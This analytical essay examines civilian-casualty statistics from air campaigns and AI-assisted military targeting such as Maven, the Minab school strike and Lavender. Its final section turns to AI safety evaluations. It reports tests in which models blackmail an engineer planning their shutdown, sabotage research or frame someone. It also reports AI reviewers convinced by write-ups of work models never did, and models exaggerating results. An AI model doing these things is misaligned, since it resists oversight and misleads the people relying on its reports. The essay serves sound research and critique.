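*The Weapons That Kill Civilians* (Hicks, Dardagan and colleagues, 2009), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, examined which weapons had killed Iraqi civilians in the first five years of the war. The researchers used the database of Iraq Body Count, a group that some of them helped to run, which records civilian deaths using news reports, hospitals and morgues. The database held 91,358 deaths from those five years. The researchers left out 10,027 deaths in prolonged fighting, such as the two battles for Falluja,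 and 20,850 that appeared only in hospital and morgue totals, because they could not reliably link these to a particular use of a weapon. That left 60,481 deaths in 14,196 events, none longer than two days.

Hicks and her colleagues then averaged the deaths per event for each weapon. Aerial bombs killed 17 civilians per event, missiles from aircraft killed 8, and suicide bombers on foot killed 16. The average for all weapons was 4, according to Iraq Body Count's summary of the findings, *The Weapons That Kill Civilians* (2009). Among people killed in air attacks whose sex or age was reported, 46 percent were female and 39 percent were children, compared with 11 and 9 percent for all weapons together. They concluded that governments should prohibit bombing in civilian areas unless they can demonstrate, for example by monitoring casualties, that civilians are being protected.

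The figure of 17 is an average of only those events that killed at least one civilian, so it does not measure the toll of an average bombing. *Violent Deaths of Iraqi Civilians, 2003–2008*, the follow-up study by Hicks, Dardagan and colleagues (2011), reports the underlying counts of 28 events and 479 deaths. If crews had carried out 1,000 bombings in all (an invented number), the average would have been about 0.5 civilian deaths per bombing.

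The average is also uncertain because it comes from so few events. Its standard error is 3.6, so the true figure could plausibly be from 10 to 24. The follow-up lists 252 air attacks without ground fire, which killed an average of 9 civilians each. Reports gave no age for 391 of the 479 people killed by bombs, and journalists may have been quicker to mention women and children than men. The researchers did not separate guided bombs from unguided ones.

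Leaving out prolonged fighting probably affected the results for air power more than those for any other weapon. According to the follow-up, coalition forces killed 11,516 civilians in the five years, but the analysis by weapon excluded almost two-thirds of those deaths. Most of the excluded deaths occurred in the first year, when the bombing was heaviest.

Meilinger uses the same database to defend air power. He reports that air strikes caused about 9,500 of some 85,000 civilian deaths through 2008, but only 2.6 percent of the 60,922 deaths after 2005. His numbers also imply that air strikes caused about a third of the deaths through 2005, or about 7,900 of roughly 24,000. The share fell partly because coalition forces killed fewer people, 693 in the fourth year of the war compared with 7,252 in the first. It also fell because unidentified attackers, including militias, insurgents and criminals,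 killed 26,480 people in the fourth year, up from 5,655 in the first.

Air strikes caused a small part of the violence in Iraq, but those that killed anyone often killed a group of people. Neither finding gives the chance that a guided bomb would kill a civilian. To calculate that, researchers would need to know how many strikes harmed nobody, and Hicks and colleagues note that the armed forces had not released systematic data on such strikes.

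### Drones and crewed aircraft

Larry Lewis found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. The number of casualties per incident was about the same for both, which most commentators ignored. Lewis told Geographical Imaginations that an engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that harms civilians.

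An invented example shows how both results can be true:

| | Engagements | Incidents | Casualties per incident | Total casualties | Casualties per engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 0.03 |
| Drones | 100 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 0.3 |

In this example, drones are ten times as likely to harm civilians each time they fire, yet they harm no more people in total, and a drone strike that harms civilians is no worse than any other strike that does. Lewis stressed that his finding did not mean drones had caused more casualties overall. He also said the rate applied to one country at one time, and he would not expect it to repeat exactly. The time was unusual because, as Kelly points out in *Drones Far Deadlier to Civilians Than Conventional Aircraft*, General Petraeus had just reversed his predecessor's limits on air strikes. Lewis's data are classified, so outsiders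 can't check whether the drones' rate was higher because they attacked harder targets.

A much larger ratio came from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation. In *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, Zenko and Wolf concluded that a drone strike was roughly thirty times as likely to kill a civilian as a strike by a crewed aircraft. They acknowledged that no wholly reliable data existed. For drones, they averaged the estimates of three groups that monitor American strikes, mostly in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. For crewed aircraft, they used figures from the war against ISIS and the air strikes in Afghanistan, taking the deaths in Afghanistan from United Nations reports.

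The ratio of thirty therefore compares different wars as well as different aircraft, with different strike rules, targets and people doing the counting. For the war against ISIS, Zenko and Wolf averaged the Pentagon's count with the far higher one from Airwars. Because the Pentagon's count was so much lower, the average was about half the Airwars figure, and using Airwars alone would have nearly doubled the death rate they gave crewed aircraft in that war.

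Any single rate for drones also hides large changes over time. Civilian deaths per strike in Pakistan dropped sharply after mid-2011. Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* reports that drones killed almost no civilians there in 2013, while deaths from drones in Afghanistan reportedly rose several-fold that year. Lewis's comparison is better evidence because it covers both kinds of aircraft in the same country and year. It is enough to refute Obama's claim that conventional aircraft are more likely to harm civilians, at least as a general rule.

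### How investigators count the dead

Armed forces usually begin with their own strike records, then review reports of civilian harm and accept those they find credible. In January 2015, after five months of bombing ISIS, the Pentagon announced that it had looked into 18 reports and rejected 13, with the other five still open. The coalition eventually admitted 1,417 civilian deaths for the whole campaign, while Airwars estimated at least 8,300. For any given number of strikes, the Airwars estimate gives a death rate almost six times as high as the coalition's, a larger gap than the one between the death rates of the Kosovo and Afghan campaigns.

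Estimates can differ just as widely when the numbers are small. The US military said its strikes in Somalia in 2017 had killed no civilians, but Amnesty International investigated five strikes there and found 14 civilian deaths. According to Small Wars Journal, after air strikes in Afghanistan's Kunduz province the same year, the United Nations reported 10 civilian casualties and local sources reported as many as 55, while American investigators found no evidence of any.

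Airwars and Iraq Body Count work mainly from published reports. This lets them cover a whole war, but they miss deaths that nobody reported and may repeat false claims. Iraq Body Count found that no single news source covered much more than half of the lethal incidents, so its staff combined reports from more than 200 outlets and cross-checked the entries to avoid counting anyone twice.

Site visits give the most convincing evidence about a particular strike. After the Kosovo campaign, the Pentagon said that civilians had died at 30 targets, and Serbia claimed at least 1,200 deaths. Time reported that Human Rights Watch inspected the bomb sites and found deaths at three times as many places as the Pentagon had admitted, but fewer than half as many deaths as Serbia had claimed. These visits are slow, and investigators need safe access, which they seldom have while the bombing continues.

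Household surveys can find deaths that no journalist heard about. Interviewers visit a random sample of homes, ask who has died and how, and scale the answers up to the whole population. Interviewers for the Iraq Family Health Survey visited 9,345 households and recorded 164 violent deaths. A count of 164 has a standard error of about 13 (its square root), so chance could make the result 16 percent too high or too low, and more if the violence was concentrated in a few districts. If one death in ten came from an air attack, the survey would contain only about 16 such deaths, far too few to compare guided bombs with unguided ones. Families may also be afraid to say that a dead relative was a fighter.

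Researchers must also choose which figure to use when reports of the same strike disagree. Hicks and colleagues used the highest credible figure, because Iraq Body Count had found that later evidence usually confirmed it. Lewis used the lowest estimates in his study of Pakistan, and Airwars' 8,300 is also a minimum. Comparing two of these studies may therefore mean comparing a high estimate with a low one.

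### Who counts as a civilian

A casualty rate also depends on how investigators classify people whose role is unknown. Under the laws of war, an attacker in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian. In his report on Pakistan, Lewis argued that analysts should treat the unidentified dead the same way, and he criticised groups that counted only confirmed civilians. He also cited a 2012 New York Times report that the Obama administration counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence later proved him innocent. The White House eventually denied this. Just Security objected that the legal presumption governs an attacker's conduct before a strike and is not evidence of who died in it. It is very unlikely that every unidentified person was a civilian.

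Suppose that 20 strikes kill 100 people: 60 known fighters, 10 known civilians and 30 people nobody can identify. An official who presumes that the 30 were fighters will report 10 civilian deaths, or 0.5 per strike. An analyst who applies Lewis's rule will report 40, or 2 per strike. Someone who assumes that the 30 included the same proportion of civilians as the identified dead will report about 14. The highest rate is four times the lowest, although all three use the same death toll.

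Ratios of civilians to fighters are even more sensitive. Meilinger cites Israeli figures showing that air strikes killed about one civilian for every militant before 2004, and one for every 100 in the second half of 2007. If investigators moved only three of the dead from one group to the other, a ratio of 1 to 99 would become 4 to 96, or 1 to 24. (The Israelis also acknowledge that the ratio went back to about 1 to 1 when their ground troops fought in crowded parts of Lebanon and Gaza with heavy air support.)

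### Claims that hold on every count

Recent American and NATO air campaigns killed far fewer civilians than the bombing of Germany, Japan or Vietnam, even by the highest estimates given here. Greenpeace estimated 5,000 civilian deaths in the Gulf War and Serbia estimated 1,200 in the Kosovo campaign, while Lewy attributed 65,000 to American bombing of North Vietnam alone.

Deaths per bomb did not fall steadily as guided weapons became more common. Greenpeace's figure gives at most 2.5 deaths per 100 bombs for 1991, Serbia's gives 5.1 for 1999, and Human Rights Watch's count gives 8.2 for Afghanistan in 2006 and 2007. All but two of the harmful strikes in Afghanistan in those years supported troops under fire.

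Official counts by the attacking side have been too low wherever independent investigators reached enough sites to check. Counts can also be too high, as Serbia's was.

Guided weapons probably kill fewer civilians than unguided ones when crews use them against the same target. The evidence is mostly indirect, in that crews need far fewer bombs and fewer of those land in the wrong place. None of these studies compares guided and unguided bombs on similar targets, and Conetta notes that official claims about accuracy rest on controlled tests rather than casualty surveys.

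## AI-assisted targeting: the promise made again

Guided weapons made misses rare, but attackers still mistook civilians for fighters and killed people beside real targets. Companies that sell AI to armed forces now promise to reduce both kinds of death. Doing so could help civilians more than further gains in accuracy would.

### The case for the software

Targeting officers don't have time before a strike to go through by hand all the aid workers' reports, news photographs and social media posts about a town. These may show that families have moved into a disused warehouse. Palantir's engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that their software could go through this material. An aid group might have reported, for example, that displaced families were living beside the car-bomb factory at Hawija.

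Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian buildings. It always uses the No Strike List, a worldwide list of certain civilian sites. Because that list can be out of date, Palantir suggests that customers add newer data, such as mobile phone locations. Customers also set the circle's width and how many times officers must run the check. A second program, Target Workbench, uses AI to spot civilians who are only passing through, and an officer confirms or rejects each sighting. Palantir's engineers insisted that a person decides whether to strike.

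Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, also thinks AI could help armed forces harm fewer civilians. Software could, for example, predict more accurately how a weapon would damage a power or water system, given the local terrain and building materials.

Retired general David Deptula sees a different benefit. He said planners told him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because the rules for some targets required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Software that quickly gave commanders this assurance would let them strike sooner. He recalled that strict rules in Afghanistan had once made American forces miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people had died as a result.

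Officers could use the same software for a more thorough check, as Palantir's engineers described, or a faster one, as Deptula did. If they use it mainly to save time, they will carry out more strikes. Deptula would not use such tools against China, where he expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day and thinks the most valuable ones would be in bunkers far from civilians. A defence official told the magazine that speed makes war much more dangerous for civilians.

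### From sensor data to a proposed target

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained software to recognise people and vehicles in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after protests and Palantir took over.

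Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how US forces used the system against Iran in 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Combined with Shabibi's account, his description gives roughly this sequence:

1. The system collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and written reports.
2. Computer vision, software trained on large numbers of images, marks objects that look like military vehicles, people or equipment.
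3. The system puts everything on one map, which the military calls a common operating picture.
4. An object on the map becomes a proposed target, supported by whatever the system has linked to it.
5. The system identifies the friendly unit best placed to attack and suggests a direction of approach and a weapon.
6. An officer approves or rejects the strike.

Mistakes can enter at the second step. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, thick foliage and decoys reduce Maven's accuracy, which can fall below 30 percent in desert like that of western Iraq. Newer versions may be much more accurate.

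Even a perfect score would only show that the software could tell a truck from a tank. In October 2019, as US special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third. The survivor, Barakat, said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software found what people had missed, as its makers had promised, but did not identify who was in the vehicle.

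Steps three and four create a different problem, because each clue affects how people read the next. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates this with a fictional man called Christo. Software detects trucks at a disused community centre. A translation program renders a message from a phone there as "launching soon", and the analyst cannot read the dialect. Another program links the phone to Christo and rates him seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, partly because of his online contacts. The analyst has three minutes, skips some of the evidence and confirms the rating. A drone's software then detects people loading crates, and by then the crates look like weapons. The watchers in Kabul in 2021 made the same kind of mistake over eight hours, mostly without such software.

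Scores like Christo's are also less reliable than they seem, because most people in a town are not fighters. Suppose a town has 20,000 adults, 400 of them fighters, and the software gives a high score to 80 percent of the fighters but only 5 percent of everyone else. It will flag 320 fighters and 980 civilians, so about three-quarters of the list will be civilians. If engineers cut the error rate among civilians to 1 percent and the software still flags the same number of fighters, the list will contain 196 civilians, more than a third of the total. Analysts therefore need other evidence about each person, and time to examine it.

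The military values Maven mainly for saving time. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then headed the US agency that analyses satellite images, said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He also said a team of 20 at Fort Bragg had outperformed the 2,000 people who did the same work for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision.

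### Somalia before and after Maven

The only published comparison of civilian harm before and after an armed force adopted this software comes from Somalia. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes there to compare the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. Shabibi chose that month because Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives it as the date the software arrived at Baledogle Airbase. The first three rows below are the study's findings, as relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the last row is derived from them.

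| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase came from the number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The rest came from a higher toll per strike, but the evidence for that part is weak. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is only about nine, and with numbers this small, a gap like the one between 1 in 7 and 1 in 5 would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if the risk of each strike had stayed the same.

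Maven may not have caused the increase in strikes either. In March 2017, nine months before the software arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This lifted Obama's near-certainty standard there, according to The Intercept (2020), though the White House would neither confirm nor deny it. Shabibi also cites this change, and adds that the administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and that the military used more private contractors.

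The "before" period therefore contains about fifteen months under the strict rules and nine under the loose ones. A month-by-month count would be more informative. Strikes should have started to rise in spring 2017 if the new rules were responsible, and after December if Maven was. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps used this approach to look for the effect of the near-certainty standard in Pakistan. A monthly count still could not show which strikes had used the software, because that information is classified.

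Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed. The study's narrower claim, that there is no evidence the software reduced harm, is well supported. Somalia should have been a good place to look for a reduction, because engineers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But the early models were poor, and Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. A better version under stricter rules might have had a different effect.

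### Iran and the school at Minab

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The coalition against ISIS carried out fewer strikes than that in Iraq and Syria in all of 2017. Brian Hudson, a commentator critical of the Maven system, says it supported almost all of the American strikes on Iran.

About 1,700 civilians reportedly died in the fighting. Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, two law professors writing for the Lieber Institute, ask why the toll was so high if the systems are so precise. But a death toll alone can't show how precise the strikes were, because it also depends on how many there were. If American strikes had caused all 1,700 deaths, they would have killed about 13 civilians per 100 strikes, compared with the 34 that Airwars' figures give for the coalition in 2017. Israel was bombing too, so the American rate was probably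 lower. The comparison is very rough, since many of the targets in Iran were military bases, while in 2017 the coalition was fighting in the cities of Mosul and Raqqa. Dorsey and Moffett's stronger argument is that the software produces more targets, but not necessarily better ones.

The deadliest known mistake came on the first morning, when two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed and 95 wounded, and other reports give up to 175 dead. At least 123 of the dead were children. The school stood next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been part of it. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported the military's preliminary finding that officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

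*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report, based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, that described the review's findings. By 2017, walls separated the school from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The military had listed the site as a military one for years.

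The review listed AI as one of several contributing factors, along with staff cuts, so Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI overstates its findings. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists looked at the Minab site before the strike. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped staff finish target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

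Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, though, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed.

In March, several sources said AI had not chosen the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. Much of the suspicion fell on Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Palantir had built into Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays earlier reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, for *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*,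 that Claude did not draw up target lists. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concludes that a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part.

These accounts can all be broadly true. People created the false record, and it was years out of date when the war began. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) places Minab alongside earlier American strikes, including the 2015 strike on a hospital in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. The error at Belgrade in 1999 also got past several human reviews. But at Minab the software seems to have helped officers approve targets faster than they could check them, and some officers relied on it for checks that, by its maker's account, it was not meant to do.

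Software can improve a target list and still lead to more mistakes. Suppose officers consider 100 targets a day, one of them wrong, and careful review catches nine out of ten errors. They would strike a wrong target about once in ten days. Software then halves the share of wrong targets but raises the number of targets to 1,000 a day, which gives five wrong ones. If hurried reviewers catch only half of those, officers strike 2.5 wrong targets a day, 25 times as many as before. To return to the original rate with the same hurried review, the software would have to cut the share of wrong targets to one-fiftieth of its original level.

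A program like Palantir's new function could easily have caught this error, since commercial satellite images had shown the school for years. That supports the makers' claim about what software could do. But a search for schools near the target would have helped only if one of the lists it used included this school.

### Gospel and Lavender

Israel used AI targeting systems in Gaza, including Gospel and Lavender. Gospel proposes targets so quickly that Israeli officers have compared it to a "mass assassination factory", according to Airwars. Lavender identifies people, and at one stage it had listed 37,000 potential targets based on apparent links to Hamas. An Israeli intelligence source described spending about 20 seconds on each name and adding nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

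At 20 seconds per name, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If one name in twenty were wrong (a hypothetical rate), the list would include 1,850 people who were not fighters, and the officer could not learn much about any of them in 20 seconds.

The Israeli military says that human analysts make the final decision on every target and that these decisions comply with the law of armed conflict. The intelligence source also described a person approving each name, but disagrees with the military about whether that approval amounted to a check. One anonymous officer's account can't establish what was typical, and the military has not published figures on how many names its analysts rejected.

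The effects of the systems are also hard to separate from those of the strike rules, which the military loosened within hours of the Hamas attack of October 2023. The two changes probably reinforced each other. Under the old rules, officers could not have bombed most of the homes of people on Lavender's list, and without such systems they would have run short of targets sooner. The Washington Post found that the military used AI tools to keep up the pace of strikes after it used up the list of Hamas targets it had compiled over years. Spink cites that report as an example of the tension between striking quickly and taking the time to find out whether civilians are present.

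### Do officers defer to the machine?

Many lawyers and ethicists worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without proper scrutiny. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, thinks they have repeated this concern so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), he points to an opposite tendency that researchers call algorithmic aversion, in which people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

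Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran an experiment to see which tendency was stronger. They asked participants whether to approve strikes, and varied whether the supporting information came from human intelligence officers or a decision-support system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from the officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. This difference disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

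Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations, though it is still evidence against the idea that people automatically trust a computer more than a colleague. But making a decision in an experiment isn't much like approving dozens of names a day for weeks. An officer who starts out suspicious may stop looking closely after the first few hundred names, particularly if commanders want more targets. Extra detail also made participants as willing to trust the system as they were to trust the human officers, which is good if the system is right but dangerous if its details make a persuasive case against the wrong person.

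The experiment also tested a different kind of trust from the one at Minab. Participants had to decide whether to accept a recommendation, whereas some CENTCOM staff took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Suppose 1 percent of a database's entries are out of date. If a program catches 80 percent of them, an entry it does not flag has about a 0.2 percent chance of being out of date. If the program does not check for outdated entries, the chance is still 1 percent, five times what an officer who assumes it does check would expect.

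### More lawful targets

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argue that software which finds targets quickly will erode what they call the principle of restraint, even if the software never makes a mistake. The law of war does not require an army to attack every lawful target. The principle refers to armies' usual practice of attacking far fewer targets than the law allows, for moral or practical reasons or because they could not find them all.

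Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If commanders attack most of them and each attack kills a few bystanders, the total death toll could be enormous even if every attack is legally proportionate. Deptula blames the 45-day wait for approval on excessive caution, but on Shereshevsky and Shany's view, such delays also limited how much an army could destroy.

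As Shereshevsky says, the argument that targeting software increases destruction by supplying more targets is untested. The main objection is that the RAF and LeMay's bombers destroyed cities without such software, because their commanders wanted to. Shereshevsky asks whether a state fighting a bitter war in a city would do much less damage without decision-support systems, or would bomb as much as its human analysts made possible. The Washington Post's account of Gaza suggests that a shortage of targets had limited the bombing there and that software removed that limit. The argument is much weaker for Somalia, where the rules changed first.

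As one remedy, Shereshevsky and Shany suggest a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on such systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. But somebody would have to define "high-value", and an enemy might put its fighters among civilians to push every strike over the limit. A cap on total civilian harm for a day or a campaign, like the daily limit that Israel dropped early in the war, would fit their argument better, because a limit for each strike doesn't restrict the number of strikes.

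### What outsiders can't check

| Claim | Evidence so far | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Software lets a few people process far more targets | Shown: officials' statements, and the pace of strikes on Iran | Little doubt remains |
| It can find civilians whom people miss | Plausible: demonstrations, and the public images of Minab | Its warnings in real strikes, compared with what investigators found afterwards |
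| Maven raised civilian deaths in Somalia | Plausible: deaths rose, but the rules changed first | Secret: a list of the strikes that used it |
| Over-reliance on Maven contributed to the Minab strike | Plausible: officials' accounts of a review | Secret: the review itself |
| Officers approve whatever the system proposes | Disputed: one experiment against, one Israeli officer's account in favour | Secret: the share of proposals that officers reject |
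| Faster targeting increases lawful destruction | Plausible: theory, and reporting on Gaza | A similar war fought without the software |

The US military may not know whether AI helped to select the target in a strike that killed a civilian. On the night of 2 February 2024, its aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. CENTCOM's chief technology officer said that month that Maven had helped to find the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked about the software, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had been used, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had meant. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm,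 and none examined the technology used to choose the target.

Official information has since become scarcer. US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, as DeCamp (2026) notes in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. The Minab inquiry remained with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering the standard review of the intelligence, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By late September the Pentagon still had not released them, although officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

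Armed forces are adopting AI targeting without waiting for this evidence. In March 2026, while the inquiry into Minab was under way, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. By November, Palantir was making civilian protection the focus of its case to Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). A spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the company's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Poland signed a contract for Maven that month, according to Adamowski's *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (2026). Also in November, governments at a United Nations conference were considering whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The definition they were considering covers only systems that both select a target and strike it, so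 a treaty that used it would not apply to Maven.

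## What the record can tell us about forecasts of safer AI

Most promises about AI safety concern general-purpose systems that answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks alone, rather than war. Some of the companies that build them publish formal forecasts of the harm these systems might do. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) forecast a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. (A model is misaligned if it pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend.) In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

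The history of bombing contains several kinds of evidence that misled capable people, and we can check whether AI developers rely on the same kinds when they forecast safer AI. That history can't tell us whether their forecasts are right.

### Good scores on the practice range

American bomber crews over Europe in 1943 missed by about three times as much as crews on the practice range in 1940. AI developers also test their models in simulated settings. In one test, a model works at a fictional company and learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Researchers record whether the model blackmails him. Other versions tempt the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

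In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of an older Anthropic model, which gave in to the temptations 22 percent of the time. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples in which the model refused temptations very like those in the test, but the rate fell only to 15 percent. Using examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3 percent, and a training set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1 percent. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which cover many more kinds of situation.

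A test score could become misleading if developers train a model on the situations in the test. Suppose a model may meet 100 kinds of situation, misbehaves 20 percent of the time in each, and is tested on 10 of them. Training on those 10 cuts the rate there to 1 percent. The test score improves by 95 percent, but the average rate over all 100 kinds falls only from 20 percent to 18.1 percent. Developers also can no longer use the test to detect a model that misbehaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call training on such cases risky for this reason. Anthropic did it with two released models. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost stopped blackmailing people in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

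Broader training worked better. The researchers wrote conversations in which a user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This set was one twenty-eighth the size of the largest one, but it matched that set's test score and gave the best overall result on the audit. The researchers think it worked because the model learned reasons as well as correct answers.

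Other researchers have had mixed results with training of this broader kind. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents about how they should behave, then put them through the usual alignment training. Two models given different documents could end up with different values even when their later training was identical. The method also substantially reduced misconduct in the dilemma tests. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI mostly affected behaviour in settings close to those documents. The effects tended to disappear after further training, and on more realistic tests it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad AI. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

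Training can carry over to new situations, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and do not claim that their methods will keep working as models grow more capable. Their separate audit was also a test, much like a second practice range for a bomber crew. Bombing well on both ranges is better evidence of skill than bombing well on one, but it doesn't show how the crew will perform under fire.

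### Judging the method

Interwar airmen came to judge a raid by what its crews had aimed at rather than by who died. AI forecasts also rely on method, but with better reason, because nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company has failed to notice. It cites the company's experience with earlier models, its training methods and its alignment tests, and adds that the company would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

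METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

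How long a forecast of low risk holds depends on why the risk is low. A bombing raid may kill nobody because the crews aimed well or because the town was empty, and if the town was empty, the next raid could still kill people. If the risk from AI is low because models can't yet do much damage, the forecast needs redoing for each more capable model.

METR's staff had much fuller access for a second review, which concerned AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best tests of models' ability to speed up AI research could no longer measure further progress because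 models scored too near the top.

People who do check outcomes may be relying on the system's own account of them. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher who asks AI models to review other models' work reports that some write-ups convince the reviewer that a model did work it hadn't done. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that kind of cheating. Reviewers' scores could also be a poor measure of real progress, partly because models that cheated exaggerated their results. In 1991, the F-117 wing similarly credited its own crews with hits that auditors later questioned. One researcher's experience can't show how common the problem is with AI, but it is a reason to check the work itself.

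### Incidents, and what to divide them by

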